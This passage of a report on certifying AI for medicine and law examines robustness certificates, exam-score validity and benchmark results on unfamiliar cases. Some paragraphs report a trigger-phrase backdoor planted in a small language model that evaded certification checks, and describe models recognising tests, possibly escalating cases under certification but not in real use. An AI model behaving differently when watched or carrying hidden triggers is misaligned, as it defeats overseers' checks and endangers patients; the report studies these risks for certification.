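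Later work supports this for other clinical predictions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that models that perform equally well can make conflicting predictions for the same patient. Conflicts became rarer when researchers used higher-capacity models that were also more accurate, or when they combined several models and allowed the combined system to give no prediction. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, because results vary between training runs, researchers need more evidence to claim that one medical-imaging model outperforms another.

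*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models that began from different random numbers. The predictions were more reliably similar for frequent words than for rare ones. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smallest models' never did. Size seems to make predictions more consistent, but an unfamiliar case may well depend on a rare word, such as the name of a new drug.

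Results on unfamiliar cases apply to the exact model that testers examined. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same data, a certifier cannot assume that the results still hold.

### Certificates for stated departures

A certifier who states in advance how far new cases may differ from the tested ones can sometimes prove something about every case within that limit. Suppose a classifier reports a tumour whenever a scan's score is above 0, and changing every pixel by up to ε moves the score by at most 4ε. If a scan scores 0.8, we can prove without testing any altered scans that the classifier will still report a tumour as long as each pixel changes by less than 0.2.

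The calculation is harder for a neural network, but a program called a solver can search the whole permitted region for a counterexample and, if there is none, prove it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that researchers have verified a small network for preventing aircraft collisions this way. The method becomes unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons, because the computing time can grow very rapidly with the network's size. It also requires the network's weights, which the makers of commercial systems seldom release.

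Such proofs usually establish that an output stays the same, which is not always desirable. Labels for 25 mg and 2.5 mg differ only by a decimal point, but the two doses may call for opposite outputs. The blood-thinner patient's record has not changed, so a guarantee of stability applies to that patient and the system keeps giving the wrong answer.

Levy and Perl propose that regulators accept a statistical estimate where a full proof is not feasible. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and a range, ε, of disturbances such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then takes inputs that the network classifies correctly, applies many random disturbances within ε to each, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. If those confidences follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the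 probability that a disturbance will cause a failure. The developer averages the results over all the inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The estimates came within 1% of the true probabilities on collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact count. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl also illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system that has a target of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured failure rate.

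The bell curve is itself a linking assumption. Estimating a very low failure rate depends on the far end of the curve, where a developer has few or no samples and must trust that the curve continues as expected. When researchers added random typing errors to language models' input, the models' confidence scores often failed the test for a bell curve. The estimates were still accurate in the cases that researchers could check exhaustively (94.44% against a true 94.61% in one), but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds when the test fails. They also warn that random sampling could miss disastrous failures confined to a narrow range of inputs. Because the procedure starts from inputs that the network gets right, it measures how often a disturbance turns a right answer into a wrong one and leaves out the cases that the network gets wrong without any disturbance.

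A small margin for sampling error also requires many images. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of t with confidence 1 − α requires n = ln(1/α) / (2t²) inputs. At 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of one in a billion and about 23,000 for a margin of 1%. By comparison, 459 independent trials without a failure would establish a 1% bound at the same confidence.

The proposal has two advantages. The authority must state publicly how much failure it will accept, and an outsider can repeat the test without seeing inside the model. But the guarantee excludes unfamiliar inputs, and Levy and Perl state that the certified rate no longer holds if conditions move materially beyond those tested. Because it covers only a bounded shift in conditions, the guarantee suits cameras better than medical systems. An engineer can specify an amount of glare, but there is no obvious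 unit for how much medical knowledge has changed in a month.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, give the 29 February problem a mathematical form. They construct two models that are identical except that one puts a large weight on a feature whose value is zero in every certification case. The models produce the same outputs on those cases, so no test that uses only inputs, outputs and right answers can tell them apart, however many cases it includes. Anyone who could read the weights would see the difference. In a demonstration where the feature became active, the altered model's accuracy was 41%, compared with 82% for the other.

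One proposal is to certify a *competence envelope*, the range of operating conditions within which both the system's predictions and its explanations are reliable enough. An explanation here is a measure of which features drive the output, and it must stay close to a trusted reference. Four stresses can push a system out of the envelope: changing inputs, scarce training data, tampering and degraded hardware.

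Shakhovska and colleagues tested models that predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages about war would be widely forwarded. They measured reliability with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate, in this case 90%. The actual rate fell from 93% in January to 82% in May as the news changed. Explanations of the models' predictions stayed stable through that change but became unstable when training data were scarce, so checking only the rate or only the explanations would have missed a problem. On medical data about breast tumours, the rate fell to between 64% and 73% for two of the methods on the cases furthest from the training data.

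The researchers also planted a misleading cue in some of the training messages. Attackers who added the cue to new messages could then fool the model 89% of the time, while the reliability measured at certification stayed near 90%. The explanations did shift, which exposed the tampering. But when the researchers planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, the attack worked almost every time and neither check caught it. They had run both checks on text without the phrase. Inspecting a model's internals is of limited help if inspectors do it only while the model handles familiar cases.

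The guarantees also depend on *exchangeability*, meaning that certification cases and later cases could be swapped without changing the statistics, or on any covariate shift staying within a stated bound. Shakhovska and colleagues accept that no certificate can hold far outside those conditions, and they want the system to abstain there. The blood-thinner patient would not trigger an abstention, because the discovery did not change the patient's record, the system's output, or the features behind that output.

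### Whether the argument condemns doctors too

The sceptical argument applies to people as well as machines. A medical board tests a candidate on a limited set of questions, and no board watches each new doctor treat 299 unfamiliar patients. Critics can reply that the argument demands too much, because it would also rule out human licensing, which hardly anyone wants to abolish.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a proof from AI developers that nobody asks of doctors. But it does not support the performance claim, because a medical licence involves no such claim, and doctors have to notice for themselves when a case is beyond them.

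Besides the examination, people's confidence in doctors rests on societies' long experience of how trained people behave when they meet something new, most recently Covid-19. Applying that experience to a newly qualified doctor assumes that people with similar bodies and training will respond in broadly similar ways. The equivalent assumption looks shakier for AI, because the retinal models shared their design, data and test scores but still diverged on images from a new camera.

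AI has an advantage here because copies of a model are identical. What physicians learn about a system in one state is therefore evidence about the same version in another, as long as the patients and the surrounding software are similar. Over several years, an authority could also record how well a developer's successive models performed in the weeks after each new statute or drug warning, which would be direct evidence about unfamiliar cases as a group. Predictions from that record would still assume that the next surprise will resemble earlier ones, but the record would show how well that assumption had held in the past.

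### Knowing how a system works

The argument's weakest premise is that evidence consists only of examined cases. Nobody tests a pocket calculator on every pair of numbers, because engineers understand how its circuits add. The same goes for the Oklahoma decision tree. Knowledge of circuits also came from observation, as a sceptic may point out, but those observations support inferences from tested sums to untested ones.

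Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what computations a neural network's learned weights perform. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge to prove how well a very small network, built like a language model, picks the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 1 to 64, there are 16.8 million possible inputs. A person who knows how the network finds the largest number can prove a minimum accuracy with less computation than running every input would take. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the program that does this, called a *verifier*, which takes the weights and a proposed explanation and works out the worst performance consistent with both.

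Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and checked that the proofs carried over to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the small errors that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to assume the worst about each one, and they compound until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The bound also applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, so a certifier must still describe the cases in advance.

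Interpretability researchers are far from supplying such an account of a model that can discuss a patient's medicines. In December 2025 the team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems that it could solve directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms completely, but it now concentrates on safety work likely to produce benefits within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and tracing the causes of bad behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as part of its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These tools may help staff catch a failure or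 explain it afterwards, but they do not yet justify a prediction about how often the model will fail on cases nobody has tried, so the sceptic's conclusion holds for today's language models.

Builders can reason much more confidently about the ordinary software around a model. Suppose the prescription service keeps a list of dangerous combinations, and fixed code blocks any renewal that matches an entry, whatever the model recommends. A programmer can read that code and show that it will block every listed pair, including pairs no patient has yet presented. This protects the apixaban patient from a mistaken renewal if someone has added the new interaction to the list, the patient mentions the supplement, and the model records its name correctly.

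## What professional examinations show about people and about AI

Authorities already trust people who pass a fairly short test to handle cases it did not cover. The multiple-choice part of the American bar examination has 200 questions, and probably none of them matches the dispute a new lawyer's first client brings in. Susan Case, then director of testing at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes those questions, explained the reasoning in the magazine The Bar Examiner in 2009. The exam samples some of the skills a new lawyer needs, and the examiners infer that the scores would carry over to a broader set of skills.

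The inference is plausible for people because of how they study. Candidates don't know which questions will come up, so they have to learn the whole subject. Few can learn it all by rote, and candidates remember a rule about eviction notices more easily when they know what the notice is for. That understanding still helps when a client's problem is new.

Case argued against judging the exam by how well it predicts a lawyer's career, because nobody has a fair measure of good lawyering across all kinds of practice, and people who fail never practise, so researchers can't compare them with those who pass. Some lawyers also know plenty of law and still miss deadlines. Several researchers have nevertheless looked for a link between exam results and lawyers' careers.

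### Exam scores and what happens to patients

Testing specialists call the link between a score and later performance *predictive validity*, and medicine has better evidence of it than law. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,744 doctors who had passed the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and 150,907 patients they treated in Pennsylvania hospitals between 2017 and 2019. After adjusting for the patients' age and illnesses and for features of the doctors and hospitals, the researchers found that patients' odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) when their doctor's score was one standard deviation higher. That is roughly the gap between an average doctor and one who outscores five in six of the others. Since 2.7% of the patients died, the difference amounts to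 about 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on a specialty certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000. By 30 days the difference had shrunk to 3.5%. The top scorers also consulted specialists 2.4% more often. This difference is small, but consulting a specialist is one thing a doctor should do when a case is unusual.

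Exam bodies were involved in both studies. Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the USMLE, carried out the first, and the lead author of the second works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). ABIM's press release, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), describes "a straight line" from good exam performance to good outcomes. That overstates the evidence, because patients were not randomly assigned to doctors in either study. But Abulela and colleagues point out that the real link may well be stronger than the measured one, because people who failed the exams never treated these patients.

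A bigger limitation for this report is that every patient in the Pennsylvania study had one of five common conditions, such as pneumonia or a heart attack. The study shows that exam scores weakly predict how well doctors handle familiar illnesses. Even for human doctors, the study leaves open whether scores predict how well they handle a new disease.

The evidence from law is thinner. In *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024), 524 recently admitted Nevada lawyers named supervisors, fellow lawyers and judges, who rated them from 1 to 5 on 26 skills. Each additional standard deviation in a lawyer's first-time bar score went with ratings about 4% higher from judges and 2% higher from supervisors, but no difference in ratings from fellow lawyers. The score alone explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings. Only 37% of the eligible lawyers took part,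 and they chose their own raters, who may have rated them generously. An older study, *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983), compared the bar results of 485 applicants with their results on two days of basic oral and written legal tasks. It found more overlap, with the tests measuring similar but not identical skills, but it compared the bar exam with another test, not with legal practice.

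### Supervised practice and adaptive expertise

An exam question supplies the relevant facts, but a trainee on a ward has to find them while a supervisor watches. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman note in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can investigate facts, counsel a client or research a novel issue.

Supervisors' ratings measure those abilities imperfectly. Gray and colleagues found no link between doctors' ratings at the end of training, even those for medical knowledge, and their patients' deaths or readmissions. Yet *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that doctors whose supervisors rated them well for professionalism and communication also got better reviews from patients in their first unsupervised year. Supervisors also teach trainees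 and can stop mistakes before they reach patients, benefits that ratings do not capture. American lawyers mostly qualify without supervised practice, but a Nevada commission recommended adding it to a knowledge exam and a performance test, according to Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023).

In the 1980s, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki introduced the idea of *adaptive expertise*, the ability to handle problems for which no routine exists. In their account, routine experts are fast and accurate on problems they know, while adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work and can change them when the problem changes. A doctor who understands how the body clears the blood thinner apixaban might hesitate over a supplement that slows the process, even if no one has yet reported a bleed from taking the two together.

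John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that ordinary tests miss much of this ability because they don't let people use books, consult colleagues or try again. In one of their examples, schoolchildren and college students both produced poor plans for saving the bald eagle. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the children asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the students asked about the ecosystems that eagles need. The students were better prepared to learn, which a mark for the plan alone would hardly have shown. Licensing exams mostly have the same restrictions, so authorities depend on years of study and supervision to develop the abilities that the exams miss.

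### The same argument about a machine

Developers and journalists often cite exam results as evidence of what an AI system can do. Written out, the argument is:

1. In people, passing the examination predicts competence in practice.
2. This AI system passes the examination.
3. So this AI system is competent in practice.

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested multimodal language models on the American exam for nuclear reactor operators. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, they call strong results on professional exams "meaningful evidence of domain expertise". But they limit their own claim to general engineering knowledge, because a reactor operator also has to pass a site-specific paper and an operating test.

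The second premise is true of many current systems. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen language models in September 2026 on 1,273 questions drawn from the American medical licensing exam. All fourteen beat the human pass mark of 60%, and the best two scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. They tested no Claude or Gemini models, so the best score available is probably higher.

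Models do well on legal exams too. The legal-software company Descrybe gave three general models 200 multiple-choice bar questions, and each got between 13 and 23 wrong (*AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini*, 2026). Descrybe was promoting a rival product, so it had no reason to overstate their scores. Law teachers in Maryland marked GPT-5.5's exam papers on the same curve as their students', and its grades ranged from B+ to A+ (TaxProf Blog, *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, 2026).

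Results on written exams abroad are more mixed. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the admission threshold of Taiwan's bar exam. On three Thai bar essays, eight models averaged 13.1 marks out of 30 and 42 students averaged 12.0, but the best student beat every model (*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026)). *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored India's top candidates on multiple-choice exams, but all five graders of a written exam on court practice preferred the human's answers.

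The best-known bar exam result for an AI system is from 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored at about the 90th percentile on a simulated exam. The following year, Eric Martínez showed that this comparison relied on February candidates, many of whom were retaking an exam they had failed. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. Newer models have made the exact figure unimportant, but his correction shows that a percentile depends on who else sat the exam.

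### The hidden premise

An exam result shows the same thing about an AI as about a person only if the abilities that go together in people also go together in the AI, and they may not. Someone who can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally can almost certainly split a restaurant bill. A pocket calculator multiplies faster, but a person has to read the bill and enter the amounts.

Examiners rarely test abilities they can assume every candidate has. No bar exam checks whether a lawyer can remember a client's request until the end of an interview, since nearly everyone capable of passing can do that. The Stanford students' chatbot for disabled tenants could lose track of an early request and still write a polished letter. An AI's high mark on a human exam is therefore weak evidence that it has the abilities examiners take for granted in people.

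Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they want to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as depression or intelligence. They call these things *constructs*, and a test has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is meant to. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that developers of medical tests for AI should also have to show that their tests have construct validity. For instance, a test of diagnostic reasoning should cover the range of real diagnostic work, and models that score higher on it should diagnose real patients better.

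They tried this on MedQA, the set of licensing questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal later used. For each question, they found ten hospital cases in which a doctor's notes mentioned the drug or diagnosis that was the right answer. They then calculated

α = P(correct on the hospital case | correct on the exam question)

If the exam were a perfect guide, α would be close to 100%. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the hospital cases, and its α was 29%. Its expected accuracy on the matching patients was therefore only one percentage point higher when it had answered the exam question correctly. Llama 3 scored lower than GPT-4 on the exam (54%) but higher on the hospital cases (48%). Across the seven models in the published results, the overall correlation works out to about zero, although Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest.

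These are old models and the experiment was a demonstration. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital cases, and two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. The hospital notes also contained a lot of irrelevant detail and no list of possible answers. Answer options still matter for newer models. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from their exam questions, the average score of twelve such models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. People would probably lose marks too, so the drop alone does not show that the models are unlike human candidates. It does show how much the multiple-choice format, which is absent when treating real patients, contributes to a score.

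Some critics think validating exam-style tests is wasted effort, because medicine changes and fixed tests go out of date. Others would rather measure directly whether a system helps doctors make decisions. Alaa and colleagues reply that few researchers can install a model in a hospital. They propose that hospitals check public tests against their own records and publish how well each test predicts results there, which would not require sharing patient data. This seems a reasonable requirement for any test a certifying body intends to rely on.

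More recent comparisons have produced mixed results. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, review an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues in which a model matched or outperformed physicians at text-based triage and at reasoning under uncertainty. They also describe tests by McCoy and colleagues of how far a new finding should change a doctor's opinion. Ten models did much worse on these tests than on multiple-choice exams and tended to change their estimates too much. Unfamiliar cases often require this kind of judgement, because the doctor has to decide how much weight to give one odd result.

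### Questions the model has already seen

A language model's training data may include the questions on an exam without anyone intending it, whereas a human candidate who had read them beforehand would be cheating. Medical exam questions are widely available online. Training data can also contain reworded equivalents that standard filters miss, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with programming tests.

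Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of memorization by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. The models also scored higher on questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 percentage points when given the options and 14.5 without them. If memory caused the whole 7.4-point advantage on a quarter of the questions, it would add about two points to the overall score, which is too little to explain a score above 90%. Most of the models' correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct.

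The method is only a rough guide, since a model may work out the question from unusual options, or may have seen a question that it cannot reproduce. A right answer to a question the model has seen is no evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar cases, so even a small advantage from having seen questions matters more to a certifier interested in those cases than to one interested in average performance.

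### Models that recognise a test

Exam questions are also easy to tell apart from real requests. A tidy paragraph about a 54-year-old man, followed by four options, reads differently from a patient's message about their tablets. If a model responds to that difference, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour at work.

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute all reported that recent models showed signs of recognising or suspecting that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. These findings come from alignment tests, which check for conduct such as deceiving users or breaking out of restrictions, and not from professional examinations. A model that suspects it is being tested also does not necessarily behave differently because of it.

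The problem is probably smaller for knowledge than for conduct, because a model that doesn't know a drug interaction can't produce it just by noticing that it is in an exam. But a prescription system might refer every doubtful case to a physician during certification, then renew similar prescriptions itself in ordinary use. This would weaken the evidence for the handover claim most, since that claim is entirely about what the system does when it should stop.

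### Are people any different?

Human competence is uneven too. Scott and colleagues mention an experiment in which 16 highly regarded lawyers took a mock version of the multiple-choice bar exam and none would have passed, though they had no reason to try hard. People also behave differently when they are observed. Hospital staff, for example, clean their hands more often when an inspector is in view. A defender of the argument may ask why such failings should invalidate an AI's results if they don't invalidate human exams.

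The reply does show that an AI system need not be uniformly good to be useful. But the studies of doctors already include the effects of human unevenness, because they found the 6% difference in the odds of death among ordinary patients, mostly treated with no examiner present. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI systems. Institutions have also had a long time to learn where people fail and to introduce safeguards such as deadline calendars and second signatures. An AI system may fail where no such safeguard exists.

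### Evidence that would support the analogy

The most direct evidence would come from a version of the Pennsylvania study with AI systems. Researchers would record the exam scores of many systems before release, then compare their error rates on similar patients in ordinary use. The systems would need to be built on a wide range of underlying models, because forty products built on three models may provide little more evidence than three products would. Examiners could deal with leaked questions by giving each system a new exam on the same day human candidates take it.

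A certifier would also want to know whether the systems with the best exam scores made the fewest mistakes on unfamiliar cases, such as those that follow a new drug warning or statute. To test whether a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, they could mix prepared cases into the ordinary queue, with safeguards to prevent real prescriptions, and compare how often it escalated those cases with how often it did so in an announced test. Having physicians check the system's work, as in the first stage of Utah's trial, would be closer to supervised practice, though a model does not learn from their corrections unless the developer builds them in.

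The main obstacle to linking an AI model's exam score to its patients' outcomes is time. The Pennsylvania data cover three years of practice, but developers now replace their models within months, so clinics would probably be using a newer model before researchers had finished. Some proposals would still require AI systems to pass these examinations to get a licence. Their supporters would need to show that the link between scores and outcomes had held from one version to the next.

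## How medical AI performs on unfamiliar cases

Most exam questions describe familiar diseases, so researchers testing medical AI on unfamiliar cases have to find or create them. One way is to test a system at a hospital whose data was not used to train it.

### Moving to another hospital

The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems released the model in 2018. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use the company's electronic records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It is a formula, far simpler than a language model, that weighs facts from the patient's record to produce a risk score, updated every 15 minutes. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade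 magazine Healthcare Innovation.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan applied Epic's sepsis prediction model to 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

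The change of hospital probably explains only part of that gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. The two groups therefore disagreed about which patients had sepsis and when it began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score may have depended on prescribing habits, which vary between hospitals.

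Results elsewhere were just as uneven. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the outside evaluations, and the lowest result is worse than random guessing. The meta-analysis pooled three of those studies, covering 922,754 patients, and found a combined result of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites.

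Some tools transfer much better. The same meta-analysis pooled five studies of Epic's model for predicting which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The pooled AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.73 Epic had reported, even though one of the studies took place in Switzerland. (Three of the five had a significant risk of bias.) A certifier therefore can't assume that every model will fail at a new hospital, or treat a developer's success with one tool as strong evidence about its next.

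Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems after staff had switched to it. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, so the improvement wasn't due to easier patients.

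However, each health system had first tuned the new model on its own past patient records, which made the hospital much more familiar to the model. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the model would have performed without this tuning. The study therefore supports only the claim that the model works at a new hospital after local tuning and a local check.

Even after tuning, the model's performance varied between sites. It was worst at the two that were purely specialist referral centres, where patients tended to stay longer and develop sepsis later. The alarm threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a certificate that set one threshold for every hospital would have been wrong for at least one of them. At Michigan's threshold, only 13% of the patients flagged there went on to develop sepsis.

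The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, and dropped patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases are included, the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases (0.6 × 0.7).

A hospital-wide AUC also barely reflects how a model performs on rare, unfamiliar patients. If 2% of the patients with sepsis and 2% of those without it were unfamiliar, and the model ranked all of them as badly as possible, the AUC would fall by less than 0.04. That is smaller than the differences between these four sites. Researchers have to test the model on unfamiliar patients separately to learn how it performs on them.

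### Changing the answers

Exam questions allow more control because a researcher can change one detail and keep everything else the same. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 100 MedQA licensing questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. In one example, the right answer had been to reassure the patient, so a doctor who knew that and couldn't find it on the list should have chosen the new option.

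All six models did worse on the altered questions. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right to 57, and o3-mini went from 65 to 54. The other four models, which were not trained to do this, each got 18 to 26 fewer right. Llama 3.3 had the largest drop, from 55 to 29.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would score the same on the altered test, because the medicine hasn't changed. That seems too strict, since a model may reason correctly and still pick the nearest option because it has learned that exam writers seldom make "none" the right answer. No doctors took the altered test, so it is unclear how many marks they would lose. The test also kept the same patient cases. Only the list of answer options was unfamiliar, and doctors don't get such a list when they see real patients.

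A later experiment suggests that the problem has shrunk. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with one stating that none of the others was correct. GPT-5.5 confidently chose a wrong answer 12% of the time. In the earlier study, the ordinary models were wrong on 38% to 57% of altered questions, and the two reasoning models on 16% and 21%.

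Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come with reasoning models. With samples this small, the gap between 12% and 16% could be due to chance. Afrasyab also told the models that one option might say the answer wasn't listed, which made the test easier. But the clinician in the earlier study had confirmed only 68 of 100 such questions, and if some of the newer questions still had a defensible answer on the list, 12% overstates the error rate.

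Extra medical training didn't protect models against a related change. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all the answer options, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B had the largest drops in score of the twelve models tested (40.0 and 37.6 percentage points), though they were the only two built specifically for medicine.

### Questions that punish habit

In the *Einstellung effect*, people who have solved many similar problems sometimes apply the usual solution even when a better one is easy to see. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect. Each contains a cue that usually calls for one response and a fact that makes that response wrong. About half include gathering more information as an answer option.

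One question describes a lethargic man who takes two blood thinners and has "Nobrain syndrome", a condition the researchers invented in which the patient has no brain. Lethargy in a patient on these drugs would normally raise fears of bleeding in the brain, and GPT-4o recommended treatment to reverse their effects, partly for that reason. The right answer was to ask for more of his history. The question requires almost no medical knowledge, and the answer could not have come from an earlier textbook.

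Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models available in December 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%, and several others did no better than guessing.

About a year later, much the same team reran the test on newer models in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, above the physicians' average, although with only five physicians the difference isn't statistically significant. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Opus was reliably right on 11 and reliably wrong on 5 over repeated attempts.

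Some of this gain may come from memory, because Kim and colleagues put the questions online in February 2025 and developers of later models could have collected them. But the newer models' written reasoning often identifies the decisive fact, and reasoning models generally did better than others. It would now be hard to argue that language models can only repeat familiar patterns. Claude Opus 4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

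*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test with a subtler trap, and the results were worse. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. The second story in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the key symptoms, so the right diagnosis is a competing disease. A model that gets the first story right and gives the same diagnosis for the second has missed the change or given it too little weight.

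GPT-5 diagnosed the first patient correctly in about 54 of every 100 pairs. In 28 of those 54, it gave the second patient the same diagnosis as the first, in 16 it switched to the right one, and in 10 it chose something else. In more than a third of its errors, its reasoning took no account of the changed symptoms. Models often repeated the first diagnosis with diseases that can look like anxiety or flu, such as pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and early HIV infection.

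These figures probably overstate the models' tendency to stick with the old diagnosis. The researchers deliberately chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally likely, so a model choosing between them at random would keep the old one half the time. However, GPT-5 favoured the old diagnosis over the new by 28 to 16, whereas random choice would favour neither. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, but the published comparison covers only AI systems, so it is unknown whether doctors would make the same mistake less often.

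Newer models caught up with physicians on the smaller test but did badly on the larger one, possibly because the facts play different roles. A man without a brain can't have a brain bleed, so one deduction is enough to answer that case. In the larger test, a changed symptom only makes one of two diseases more likely, and the model has to judge by how much. The blood-thinner patient resembles the man without a brain, provided the system knows about the new interaction, because that fact alone is enough to stop the renewal. A patient with three conflicting diseases requires the kind of weighing that the larger test measures.

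Chen and colleagues also surrounded a small model, Qwen3-32B, with software that looks up evidence and checks it for and against each diagnosis. The share of pairs in which both patients were diagnosed correctly rose from 12% to 24%. The software had learned from thousands of similar pairs, so the trap was no longer unfamiliar. Still, the result is a reason to certify the whole product and not just the model inside it.

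### Asking the model to change the case

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a MedQA case that would make a different option correct. MedGemma 27B, for instance, doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of the drug heparin. GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with bowel disease from male to female, which did not affect the answer. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25%) succeeded.

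MedGemma 27B scored highest, at 63%, although its score had shown one of the largest drops when Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options. Doing well on one kind of altered question evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on another, which matters to a certifier choosing which alterations to test.

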